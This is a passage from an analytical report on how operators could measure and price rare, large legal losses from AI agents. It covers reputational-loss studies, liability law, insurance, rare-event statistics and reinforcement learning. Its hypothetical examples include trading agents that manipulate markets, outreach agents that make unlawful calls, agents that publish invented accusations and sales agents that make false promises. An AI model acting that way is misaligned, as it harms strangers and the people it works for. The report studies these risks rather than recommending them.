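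Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with a reward for avoiding deception. This reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. If those models had deceived in 40% of turns, for example, the new rate would be about 9%. At that rate, a seller with 1,000 ten-turn conversations a day would still produce about 900 deceptive turns daily.

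The result suggests that language models don't have to deceive people to persuade them. But the reward depends on knowing the truth. In the house task, the program has a complete list of the property's features, and a shop could supply a similar list from its product specifications. A publisher has no such list for a breaking news story, where the facts an agent might get wrong are often ones nobody has established yet.

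## How large are the losses when they arrive, and who pays?

When a listed company's misconduct becomes public, its shares often lose several times as much value as the company pays in fines and compensation. This extra loss seems to occur mainly when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. If the victim is a stranger who received an unlawful call or found an invented accusation about herself, the operator may lose little beyond what a court awards her, and an operator without money may not pay the award.

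### Measuring a lost reputation

A company's accounts have no line for lost reputation, so economists estimate it from the share price. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return one would expect from the market's movement on the same days:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it usually follows the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value before the news gives the shareholders' loss. Subtracting the legal costs from that loss gives the reputational loss.

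For example, a regulator announces that a retailer worth £2 billion misled its customers. The retailer's α is zero and its β is 1.2. Over the three days around the announcement, the market falls by 0.5% and the retailer's shares fall by 3.6%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.2 × −0.5% | −0.6% |
| Abnormal return | −3.6% − (−0.6%) | −3.0% |
| Shareholders' loss | 3.0% × £2 billion | £60 million |
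| Fine and compensation | £6 million + £9 million | £15 million |
| **Reputational loss** | £60 million − £15 million | **£45 million** |

The reputational loss is a remainder, so it includes any other costs investors expect from the scandal, such as lawyers' fees and managers' time. It is only a forecast, because investors are guessing how many customers will leave.

### Misstated accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases that American federal authorities began over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. They had enough data to break down the losses of 384 companies. False accounts had made these companies look more valuable than they were, so part of each fall in share price merely corrected the overvaluation. The study subtracts an estimate of that part from the losses.

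| Part of the loss | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

For every dollar by which false accounts had raised a company's value, shareholders lost that dollar, another 36 cents to legal penalties, and $2.71 to reputational damage, which was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

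A typical case was much smaller than these totals suggest. The average company lost $397 million but the median lost $21 million, and regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies. The estimates may be too low, because about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, leaving no share price from which to measure later losses.

The ratio of 7.5 probably doesn't apply to an agent's misconduct. Karpoff and colleagues think false accounts are unusually expensive because investors and lenders rely on a company's accounts whenever they deal with it. Few investors rely on a company's cold calls in the same way.

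### Customers and strangers

Losses are hard to measure in American cases because the news comes out over years, as an investigation, then charges, then a settlement. British regulators used to announce nothing until a case was over, and then usually published the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 such announcements from 2001 to 2011. They removed those about individuals and unlisted companies, and those where the news had leaked or other news could have moved the share price, which left 40 cases. The table gives averages as a percentage of the company's value.

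| Cases | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Harm to third parties (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | None detected |

Armour and colleagues summarise the reputational loss as nearly nine times the fine. The loss is about five times the fine and compensation combined, which is the better ratio to compare with the American figure.

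The difference between the last two rows matters more for agents. A customer who learns that a company misled people like her can leave or demand better terms, which someone who never dealt with the company cannot do.

The evidence for this difference has some weaknesses. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have ignored because they seemed technical, and only two involved market misconduct. With 14 cases, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 2.6%, so a moderate loss is possible. Controlling for the company's size, its industry, the penalty and the date roughly halved the gap between the two groups. When Armour and colleagues added back the cases with leaks and other news, the average fall in the customer and investor group shrank to 1.32%.

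Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had. One suggested explanation is that their sample included milder cases. Earlier American research also supports the distinction between harm to customers and harm to third parties. Karpoff and colleagues cite a study of environmental violations, where the harm falls on third parties, that found no important reputational loss. This distinction is therefore better supported than any particular ratio.

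A shop that emails its own customers under a false subject line risks the larger kind of loss. The loss may be smaller when the victims are mostly strangers to the operator, such as people on a purchased call list, traders misled by a spoof or a person falsely accused in an article. In the earlier example of closing-price manipulation, the firm came out ahead if the chance of a penalty was below about 18%. If it had cheated its customers and lost reputation at the British rate for such cases (about 7.5 times the legal payments), that threshold would have been about 2%. Because the victims were strangers, the threshold may stay near 18%.

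When an agent harms strangers, then, most of the operator's cost has to come from the law. American telephone law lets people on a call list claim $500 per call, but a defamed person has no such fixed sum and may have to prove her loss. The solar company Wolf River says that false statements by Google's AI led Wolf River's customers, rather than Google's, to cancel contracts.

Strangers can still hurt an operator through the people or companies it depends on. If enough of them report its emails as spam, Gmail may stop delivering the operator's invoices. A newspaper that invents accusations may lose readers, but only if they find out.

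### Operator, vendor or model developer?

Contracts between an agent's operator, its vendor and the developer of the underlying model often put losses on the operator. Robinhood's terms, for example, put them on customers who connect a trading agent. An injured person who has signed none of these contracts can still try to sue all three.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whether it was trading, doing outreach or publishing. The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

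The provision is narrow because the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. A publisher whose agent invents a bribery accusation can no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it can still argue that it took reasonable precautions, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more at fault. The provision also doesn't establish intent where an offence requires it, so an agent's unplanned spoofing wouldn't count as deliberate spoofing by the operator.

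The provision also doesn't determine how to divide the loss. A jury might find an operator 60% at fault for ignoring complaints, the vendor 30% for a faulty opt-out system and the model developer 10%. In California, defendants who share fault generally each owe all of the plaintiff's economic loss. If the operator is bankrupt, the vendor could have to pay far more than 30%.

Courts have not had to divide responsibility between developer and operator in the main AI defamation cases of 2026, because Google both developed and operated the systems. The Munich court held Google responsible for its AI summary, and the Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck's claim against the company to proceed. The complaint against OpenAI and Twilio over a customer's marketing texts raises the question more directly.

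Operators have fared badly when they tried to blame the software. Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the airline still had to honour a discount the chatbot had invented, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

There are good reasons to look first to the operator for payment, since it sets the agent's goal, takes the profit and receives the complaints. A model developer usually can't see whether the people on a customer's call list consented. The best argument for making vendors and developers share the cost is that they may be able to prevent a fault in thousands of agents at once and are more likely to have the money to cover the losses.

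### An operator with little to lose

A court can't collect money that a defendant doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Let x be what an operator spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of a harmful event after that spending, L the resulting liability and y the operator's assets. An operator that can pay in full, and cares only about average amounts of money, chooses x to minimise

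x + p(x) × L

If its assets are smaller than the liability, it minimises

x + p(x) × y

and therefore spends too little. Take an outreach agent with a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 liability. Checking every recipient's consent would cost $5,000 and cut the chance to 2%.

| | Operator that can pay in full | Operator with $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the check | $10,000 | $3,000 |
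| Expected payment with the check | $2,000 | $600 |
| Saving from the check | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| Is the check worth $5,000? | Yes | No |

The poorer operator may also run a campaign that costs more on average than it brings in. If a campaign brings in $6,000, an operator that pays its losses in full would lose money on average, with or without the check. The poorer operator, with $30,000, would skip the check and come out $3,000 ahead on average.

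Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when operators are liable only for negligence, because an operator that takes proper care then owes nothing. In this example, the check would be worthwhile for an operator with more than $50,000, compared with $62,500 if it were liable regardless of care. American defamation law, which requires fault, therefore has a small advantage over the telephone law, which sets a fixed sum per call.

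Agents probably make the problem worse, since they let people with few assets act on a large scale. The earlier campaign of 50,000 unlawful calls earned $45,000 and risked $25 million in damages. A firm able to pay those damages would profit on average only if the chance of having to pay them was below 0.18%. A sole trader who started with $100,000 would have $145,000 after the campaign and could lose no more than that, so he would profit on average unless the chance of a ruinous judgment exceeded 31%.

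An operator that could go bankrupt before paying for all the harm its agent causes would understate that harm even if it included every legal cost in the agent's score, because it can't lose more than its own assets.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the operator pays for the expected harm through its premium. The operator wouldn't buy much cover by choice, since in the example seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that it could never have paid itself. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care only if insurers can observe how much care the operator takes. If they can't, the insured operator no longer risks even its $30,000 and has less reason to be careful.

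Lawmakers could instead require operators to hold minimum assets, but this would exclude some small operators who would have behaved well. They could also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the operator. A vendor that can suspend an agent fits that description better than a distant model developer.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

American companies often expect their general liability policy to cover a defamation claim, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to remove that cover for generative AI with standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. One of its forms excludes defamation and advertising claims but not claims for physical harm. Standard policies have long excluded claims under the American laws on unsolicited calls and emails, so an outreach agent's operator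 may have had little cover even before the new forms.

Some insurers have sought broader exclusions. The newsletter aicentral reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, adds that Verisk is considering a separate exclusion for agents. The insurance broker Marsh, which represents companies buying cover, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

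Insurers worry about many claims arriving together. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, it expects about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. According to aicentral, an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not a failure that spreads through a widely used model.

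Insurers may still be able to price these losses despite the exclusions, which are optional. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that traditional policies still cover many AI losses and that insurers are marketing separate AI policies. An insurer might exclude AI from a general policy partly to charge for it separately. Jones Day advises policyholders, which gives it some reason to interpret existing policies broadly.

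Insurers limit what the separate policies cover and how much they pay. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests a model and reviews the client's risk management before offering cover, and refuses anything related to medical diagnosis. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, less than half of what Wolf River is claiming from Google. Insurers evidently think they can price some AI losses if they inspect the system first and cap the payout.

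Shavell says insurance needs the insurer to be able to observe care, and Armilla tries to do this with its tests. But such tests go out of date as the agent or its prompt changes, so the insurer would have to keep checking. Much of what it needs to see is in the operator's logs.

When an insurer excludes defamation claims, a large publisher has more reason to check its agent's stories, because it would now pay the whole claim itself. An operator with only $30,000 can lose no more than that, and the person its agent defames can no longer collect the rest from an insurer.

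## How many outcomes does it take to see a rare, very large loss?

Even if an operator charged every loss to the responsible agent on the day it happened, the agent's score could be misleading for years, because a very rare loss usually won't have happened yet.

Suppose a trading agent has two variants, neither of which changes over time. The aggressive one earns $2,000 a week more than the compliant one, but each week it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a week, so the aggressive variant leaves its operator $3,000 a week worse off on average. For now, we assume that each week's outcome is independent of the others.

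### A hundred quiet weeks

The chance of n weeks without a loss is (1 − 1/2,000)^n, which is about 95% for 100 weeks. The table shows what an operator could see after comparing the variants for 100 weeks.

| Losses in 100 weeks | Chance | Aggressive variant's average weekly advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | +$2,000 |
| One | 4.8% | −$98,000 |
| Two or more | 0.1% | −$198,000 or worse |

The figures in the last column, weighted by their chances, average −$3,000, which is the true value. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. But each operator has only one record, and no single record of 100 weeks gives an estimate near −$3,000. If 1,000 operators made the comparison, about 951 would overrate the aggressive variant by $5,000 a week, and the other 49 would underrate it by at least $95,000 a week.

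It takes about 5,990 weeks, or 115 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. By then the aggressive variant would have earned an extra $12 million, so it would still be ahead after a single loss. The chance of no more than one loss in that time is about 20%, so about one in five records of that length would favour the wrong variant.

### The rule of three

An operator with a clean record can ask how high the chance of a loss could be without making that record surprising. By convention, "surprising" means having a probability below 5%. The highest chance p that is compatible with n clean trials then satisfies

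(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

After 100 weeks without the large loss, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on its weekly chance. The aggressive variant is worth running only if that chance is below 1 in 5,000, because the $2,000 weekly gain is one five-thousandth of the $10 million loss. The risk could therefore be as high as 150 times the break-even level. Lowering the limit to 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 weeks without the loss, or nearly 290 years.

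The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but they calculate that its true failure rate on scenarios of this kind could still be as high as 8.81%. The rule of three would give 7.5%. Their exact formula, 1 − 0.025^(1/40), gives a higher limit because it allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction instead of 5% in one.

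They also count the model's 80 runs as 40 trials, because the two versions of each scenario share most of their content. Treating all 80 as independent would have roughly halved the limit, to 4.5%.

A trial counts as free of harm only if someone would have noticed any harm by now. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. Suppose every loss surfaces four years after the week that caused it. An operator with 100 weeks without a recorded loss has no completed trials, and one with 300 such weeks has 92.

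### An upper limit is not an estimate

The limit of 3% a week implies an expected loss of $300,000 a week, which would rule out almost any agent. It would also rule out the compliant variant, because 100 quiet weeks give both variants the same limit.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using such limits in decisions, even to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate, a supposedly cautious choice, understated her chance of having the disorder. It gave 1.8%, while a more realistic rate, based partly on expert knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%.

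They recommend starting with an estimate based on other evidence, giving it the weight of a certain number of trials, and updating it as outcomes come in. Suppose the operator's lawyer puts the weekly chance of the $10 million loss at 1 in 1,000, and the operator gives this opinion the weight of 1,000 weeks of experience. After 100 weeks without the loss, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,100, which still implies an expected loss of about $9,100 a week. The estimate would reach the break-even chance of 1 in 5,000 after 4,000 such weeks.

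The estimate here depends mostly on the lawyer's opinion. An operator who claims to have no opinion must still choose how to represent that ignorance, and the choice affects the estimate. After 100 quiet weeks, two standard methods would put the chance of a large loss in the next week at 1 in 102 and 1 in 202.

Adding upper limits for separate kinds of loss also makes the total higher than it needs to be. An operator that has seen no spoofing penalty, unlawful-contact claim or defamation claim in 100 weeks could set a limit of 3% on the weekly chance of each, or 9% in total. But the same 100 weeks also give a limit of 3% on the weekly chance of any of the three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as pessimism that compounds when someone combines several limits.

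If an operator tracks 20 kinds of violation, sees some of them, and applies the rule of three to each of the rest, at least one of the resulting limits is fairly likely to be too low. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a limit of ln(M/0.05)/n that covers every unseen kind at once, where M is the number of kinds. For 20 kinds this is about 6/n, twice the 3/n from the rule of three.

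### When the size of the loss varies

Real losses don't all come to $10 million. A heavy-tailed loss is one whose rare extreme values are large enough to dominate its average. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means more extreme losses. The mean is m × α/(α − 1), as long as α is above 1, and the median is m × 2^(1/α).

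Suppose the aggressive variant's losses follow this distribution with an index of 1.2 and still average $10 million. The index is only an illustration, since legal losses may follow another pattern. But it isn't extreme, because it makes the mean loss 3.4 times the median, compared with about 19 times in Karpoff and colleagues' accounting cases.

| Loss | Multiple of the smallest | Amount |
|---|---|---|
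| Smallest | 1 | $1.7 million |
| Median | 1.8 | $3.0 million |
| Mean | 6 | $10 million |
| Exceeded by one loss in 100 | 46 | $77 million |
| Exceeded by one loss in 1,000 | 316 | $527 million |

The aggressive variant is still $3,000 a week worse on average, but now even a loss may not reveal this. The variant earns an extra $4 million in the average 2,000 weeks between losses, and 65% of losses are smaller than that. An operator who waited decades for the first loss and then saw one of $3 million could reasonably conclude that the strategy's extra earnings cover its losses.

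In this example, about 88% of losses are below the mean. The largest 1% of losses make up 46% of the total in the long run, but a sample of ten losses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) describes skewed distributions as concealing their mean, and says that over 90% of outcomes look better than the mean when the index is 1.15.

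More data helps, but slowly. For most everyday quantities, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. With a tail index between 1 and 2, the variance of a Pareto loss is infinite. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives a formula for the error of a sum that implies an average whose error shrinks in proportion to

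n^(1/α − 1)

in large samples. When α is 1.2, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 2⁶, or 64, times the data. An operator with ten losses to average would need 640. At one loss every 2,000 weeks, that means going from 20,000 weeks of records to 1.28 million.

The usual margins of error are also wrong for such losses. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) explains that when the variance is infinite, the error of the average does not follow a bell curve. The problem persists even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculates that the average of 543 observations of a Pareto quantity with an index of 3 is only as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

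If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) says that the sample average then keeps growing as data accumulates. A firm's own loss is still finite, because it can't pay more than it has. In the example, a firm with $50 million would pay about $5.8 million per loss on average, and its victims would bear the other $4.2 million. The aggressive variant would still leave the firm worse off, but only by about $900 a week.

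An operator could estimate the tail index and calculate the mean loss from it instead of waiting for the average to settle, but a small error in the index greatly changes the mean. The mean is 11 times the smallest loss at an index of 1.1, 6 times at 1.2 and 4.3 times at 1.3. A single observation can also change which distribution seems to fit. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) plots market returns and notes that a much milder distribution might have been adequate without the crash of 1987.

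### A million emails and one lawsuit

Running more copies of the aggressive variant may not provide evidence much faster, because the copies share a model and a prompt and probably trade in much the same way. Running 115 copies for a year would give 5,980 agent-weeks, almost the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing a loss if the weeks were independent. But if a regulator objects to one copy, it will object to the others, so a year without a loss may be closer to one trial than to 115.

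The same is true of outreach. Suppose a shop sends a million emails with the subject line "50% off ends tonight" and receives no legal complaint. If the emails were independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in a million on the chance of a complaint per email. But in a class action, a court would decide once, for the whole class, whether the subject line was false. The shop has therefore run only one trial, and the exact upper limit after one trial with no complaint is 95%.

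Most cases are somewhere in between. If n outcomes fall into groups of size k, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. With a million emails in one group and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 100. The upper limit then rises from 3 in a million to 3%.

The shop can still measure the reply rate very precisely, because one person's decision to reply has little to do with anyone else's. With a million recipients, it would know a reply rate of 1.5% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The same campaign therefore provides a million observations for estimating the reply rate, but perhaps only one of the unrecorded cost.

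Dependence between failures makes periods without failures more common but doesn't change the average number, as in the earlier example of an insurer whose clients all use one model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, for an average of one harmful output a day. If the failures are independent, 37% of days will have none. If they all come from a flaw that appears once a year, 364 days will have none and one day will have all 365.

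Using many different subject lines would give the shop more independent tests of its legal risk, but fewer than the number of subject lines, because one court decision can affect them all. The quiet decades before the Old Navy ruling were likewise weak evidence that the risk was low, because every retailer's record depended on the same unanswered legal question.

### Making the rare outcome more common

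Since waiting is so slow, an operator may prefer to test the agent under conditions in which the harmful action happens more often, then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues apply it to language models by sampling outputs from an altered version that misbehaves more readily. Let p(x) be the probability that the deployed model writes the text x, q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it, and h(x) equal 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not. The estimated rate of harmful outputs is the average of

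h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

over the altered model's outputs.

If a sales agent makes a false promise in one email in 10,000, a test of 500 emails has a 95% chance of finding none. The test can instead use an altered version of the agent that makes such promises in one email in ten, so 500 emails would contain about 50. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the deployed one to make each of these promises, each counts as a thousandth of a false promise. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the deployed agent's actual rate.

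In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Its value depends on how much a small test would miss. When Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

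The method assumes that the altered model can produce everything the deployed one can. If the deployed agent sometimes invents a customer review and the altered version never does, the estimate leaves out invented reviews without any warning. The operator also needs access to the model's weights, which firms that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. Finally, the operator needs a way to identify harmful outputs. A program can detect an insult, but it can't determine from an email's text whether the recipient consented to receive it.

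Rephrasing a request without changing its meaning could also shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for a slightly different one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still show which prompts came closest to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, keep the ten highest, and convert them to scores using −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to this relationship and extend it to the size of the deployment.

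Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a defamatory article, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts:

| Worst prompt in | Chance of a defamatory article | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
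| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000 in tests of dangerous requests, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

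Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for a forecast of this kind, but it wouldn't be enough for the operator of the aggressive trading variant. The true chance of a loss is 1 in 2,000, only 2.5 times the break-even chance of 1 in 5,000. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 would be within a factor of ten of the true chance and would still lead the operator to choose the wrong variant.

The method works only if the extreme scores keep following the same line beyond the test and the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A publishing agent tested on sports news and then assigned to cover the courts would violate the second condition.

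Both methods estimate how often an agent does something harmful, but not how often the harmful act leads to a penalty or how large the penalty is.

### Simulations and other firms' records

A simulation can run an agent for a million weeks in an afternoon. Suppose the aggressive variant spoofs in 2% of simulated weeks, and a penalty would cost $10 million. The operator still has to supply the chance that spoofing in a given week leads to a penalty:

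| Assumed chance of a penalty | Expected loss per week | Is the extra $2,000 worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $600 | Yes |
| 1% | $2,000 | Break-even |
| 2.5% | $5,000 | No |
| 33% | $66,000 | No |

The lowest and highest chances are the earlier detection estimates for manipulated closing prices and corporate fraud, and the range between them is wide enough to support almost any conclusion. The simulation can estimate the 2% very precisely if the simulated traders react to the agent as real ones would, but it can't estimate the chance of a penalty. Adding a simulated regulator wouldn't help, because someone would have to decide how often it catches the agent.

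Other firms' records could supply enough outcomes. If 1,000 firms ran similar agents for 100 weeks and reported every loss, their 100,000 firm-weeks of records would include about 50 losses of the kind in the example. The firms would have to be alike in the ways that affect the risk, and their losses reasonably independent.

The records would also have to be complete. Public records mostly contain firms that were caught or sued. The number of lawsuits over misleading subject lines is known fairly well, but nobody has counted the campaigns that used such lines, so the rate of lawsuits per campaign can't be calculated. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect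 is. It recommends the rule of three instead, based on the number of patients in the trials, even though this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

Insurers can estimate how often such losses occur better than most operators can, because they know how many firms they cover as well as how many make a claim. But they learn only about the losses their policies cover, because a firm has no reason to report a loss that its policy excludes.

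## What does an optimiser do with a loss it has rarely or never seen?

An optimiser treats a loss that is absent from its data as zero. When the loss does appear, the techniques that engineers use to keep training stable often shrink it until it hardly affects the agent. Both problems arise even if the operator immediately charges every loss to the responsible agent, as we continue to assume here.

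### Choosing among variants

The aggressive trading variant from the previous section earns $2,000 a week more than the compliant one, but it has a 1 in 2,000 chance each week of losing $10 million, which makes it $3,000 a week worse on average. An operator who keeps whichever variant earned more over 100 weeks will pick the aggressive one 95% of the time.

Testing more variants makes the choice worse if the ones that earn more also carry more hidden risk. Suppose the operator adds four riskier variants, each with an expected loss 2.5 times its extra earnings. The table shows how often each would win after 100 weeks if their losses were independent.

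| Extra earnings per week | Weekly chance of a $10 million loss | True result per week | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 400 | −$15,000 | 77.9% |
| $8,000 | 1 in 500 | −$12,000 | 18.1% |
| $6,000 | 1 in 667 | −$9,000 | 3.5% |
| $4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −$6,000 | 0.5% |
| $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | −$3,000 | 0.05% |
| None (compliant) | None | $0 | 0.003% |

The average winner costs the operator about $14,200 a week, five times as much as when there were only two variants. The compliant variant wins only if all five others have a loss. If one investigation could catch several variants at once, the compliant variant's chance of winning would be higher, but at most 4.9%, the chance that the mildest of the five has a loss.

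El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this kind of selection in general. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, then ask whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among the top scorers. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow a normal distribution, the correlation fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the discrepancy has a much heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can turn negative, so higher scores mean worse results. For heavy-tailed discrepancies, they suggest that a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

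They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly its content changes users' preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the measured score and the value to users had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a value to users of 986, while the best available setting had a value of 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems mostly assume that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, which isn't true of legal costs. The operator's goal is the score minus the costs, S − C, and the measure is S, so the discrepancy is C, and a large discrepancy is by definition a bad result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their theorems don't apply to cases like this. They speculate that the harm from optimising the measure would depend mainly on whether the goal's extreme values are mostly good or mostly bad. The extreme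 values are mostly bad for an agent with a steady score and rare, very large penalties.

### Training before and after the first loss

Training usually adjusts one policy gradually instead of choosing among finished variants. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when its result is better than expected and less likely when its result is worse.

Suppose an agent decides each week whether to trade aggressively. Its preference is a number θ, and the probability of aggressive trading is π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Let r be the week's reward, b the reward the agent expected and η the learning rate. A simple version of the update is

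after an aggressive week: change in θ = η × (r − b) × (1 − π)

after a compliant week: change in θ = −η × (r − b) × π

Suppose the agent starts at π = 50%, b = 1 and η = 0.1, and its rewards are measured in thousands of dollars above the compliant variant's earnings.

| What happens | r − b | Change in θ | New chance of aggressive trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive week, no loss | +1 | +0.05 | 51.2% |
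| Compliant week | −1 | +0.05 | 51.2% |
| Aggressive week, $10 million loss | −9,999 | −500 | Practically zero |

Until the loss occurs, every week makes the agent more likely to trade aggressively, even a week of compliant trading, because that week earns less than expected. At this learning rate, the chance of aggressive trading reaches 95% after about 125 weeks without the loss, and the agent has at most a 6% chance of incurring the loss in that time.

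The loss then causes an update 10,000 times as large as an ordinary one. The agent stops trading aggressively, which is right in this example. But a single loss would also make it stop if aggressive trading earned an extra $10,000 a week with the same 1 in 2,000 risk, even though aggressive trading would then be $5,000 a week better on average. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many decisions, so such a large update can also damage behaviour unrelated to the loss.

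Engineers therefore limit the size of updates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, stops rewarding further reductions in an action's probability once that probability has fallen by a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round of training. The limit is the same whether the action lost $1,000 or $10 million.

There are good reasons to limit the size of an optimiser's updates. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues studied PPO on eight simulated control tasks and found that its updates became more heavy-tailed as training went on. The extreme values came mainly from actions that seemed to turn out much worse than expected. They trace this to bias in the agent's estimates of what to expect, and conclude that PPO's limits work mostly by offsetting these extremes. Ignoring outliers makes sense when they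 are estimation errors, but a limit on update size applies equally to an outlier caused by a real $10 million loss.

### Clipping and normalising the reward

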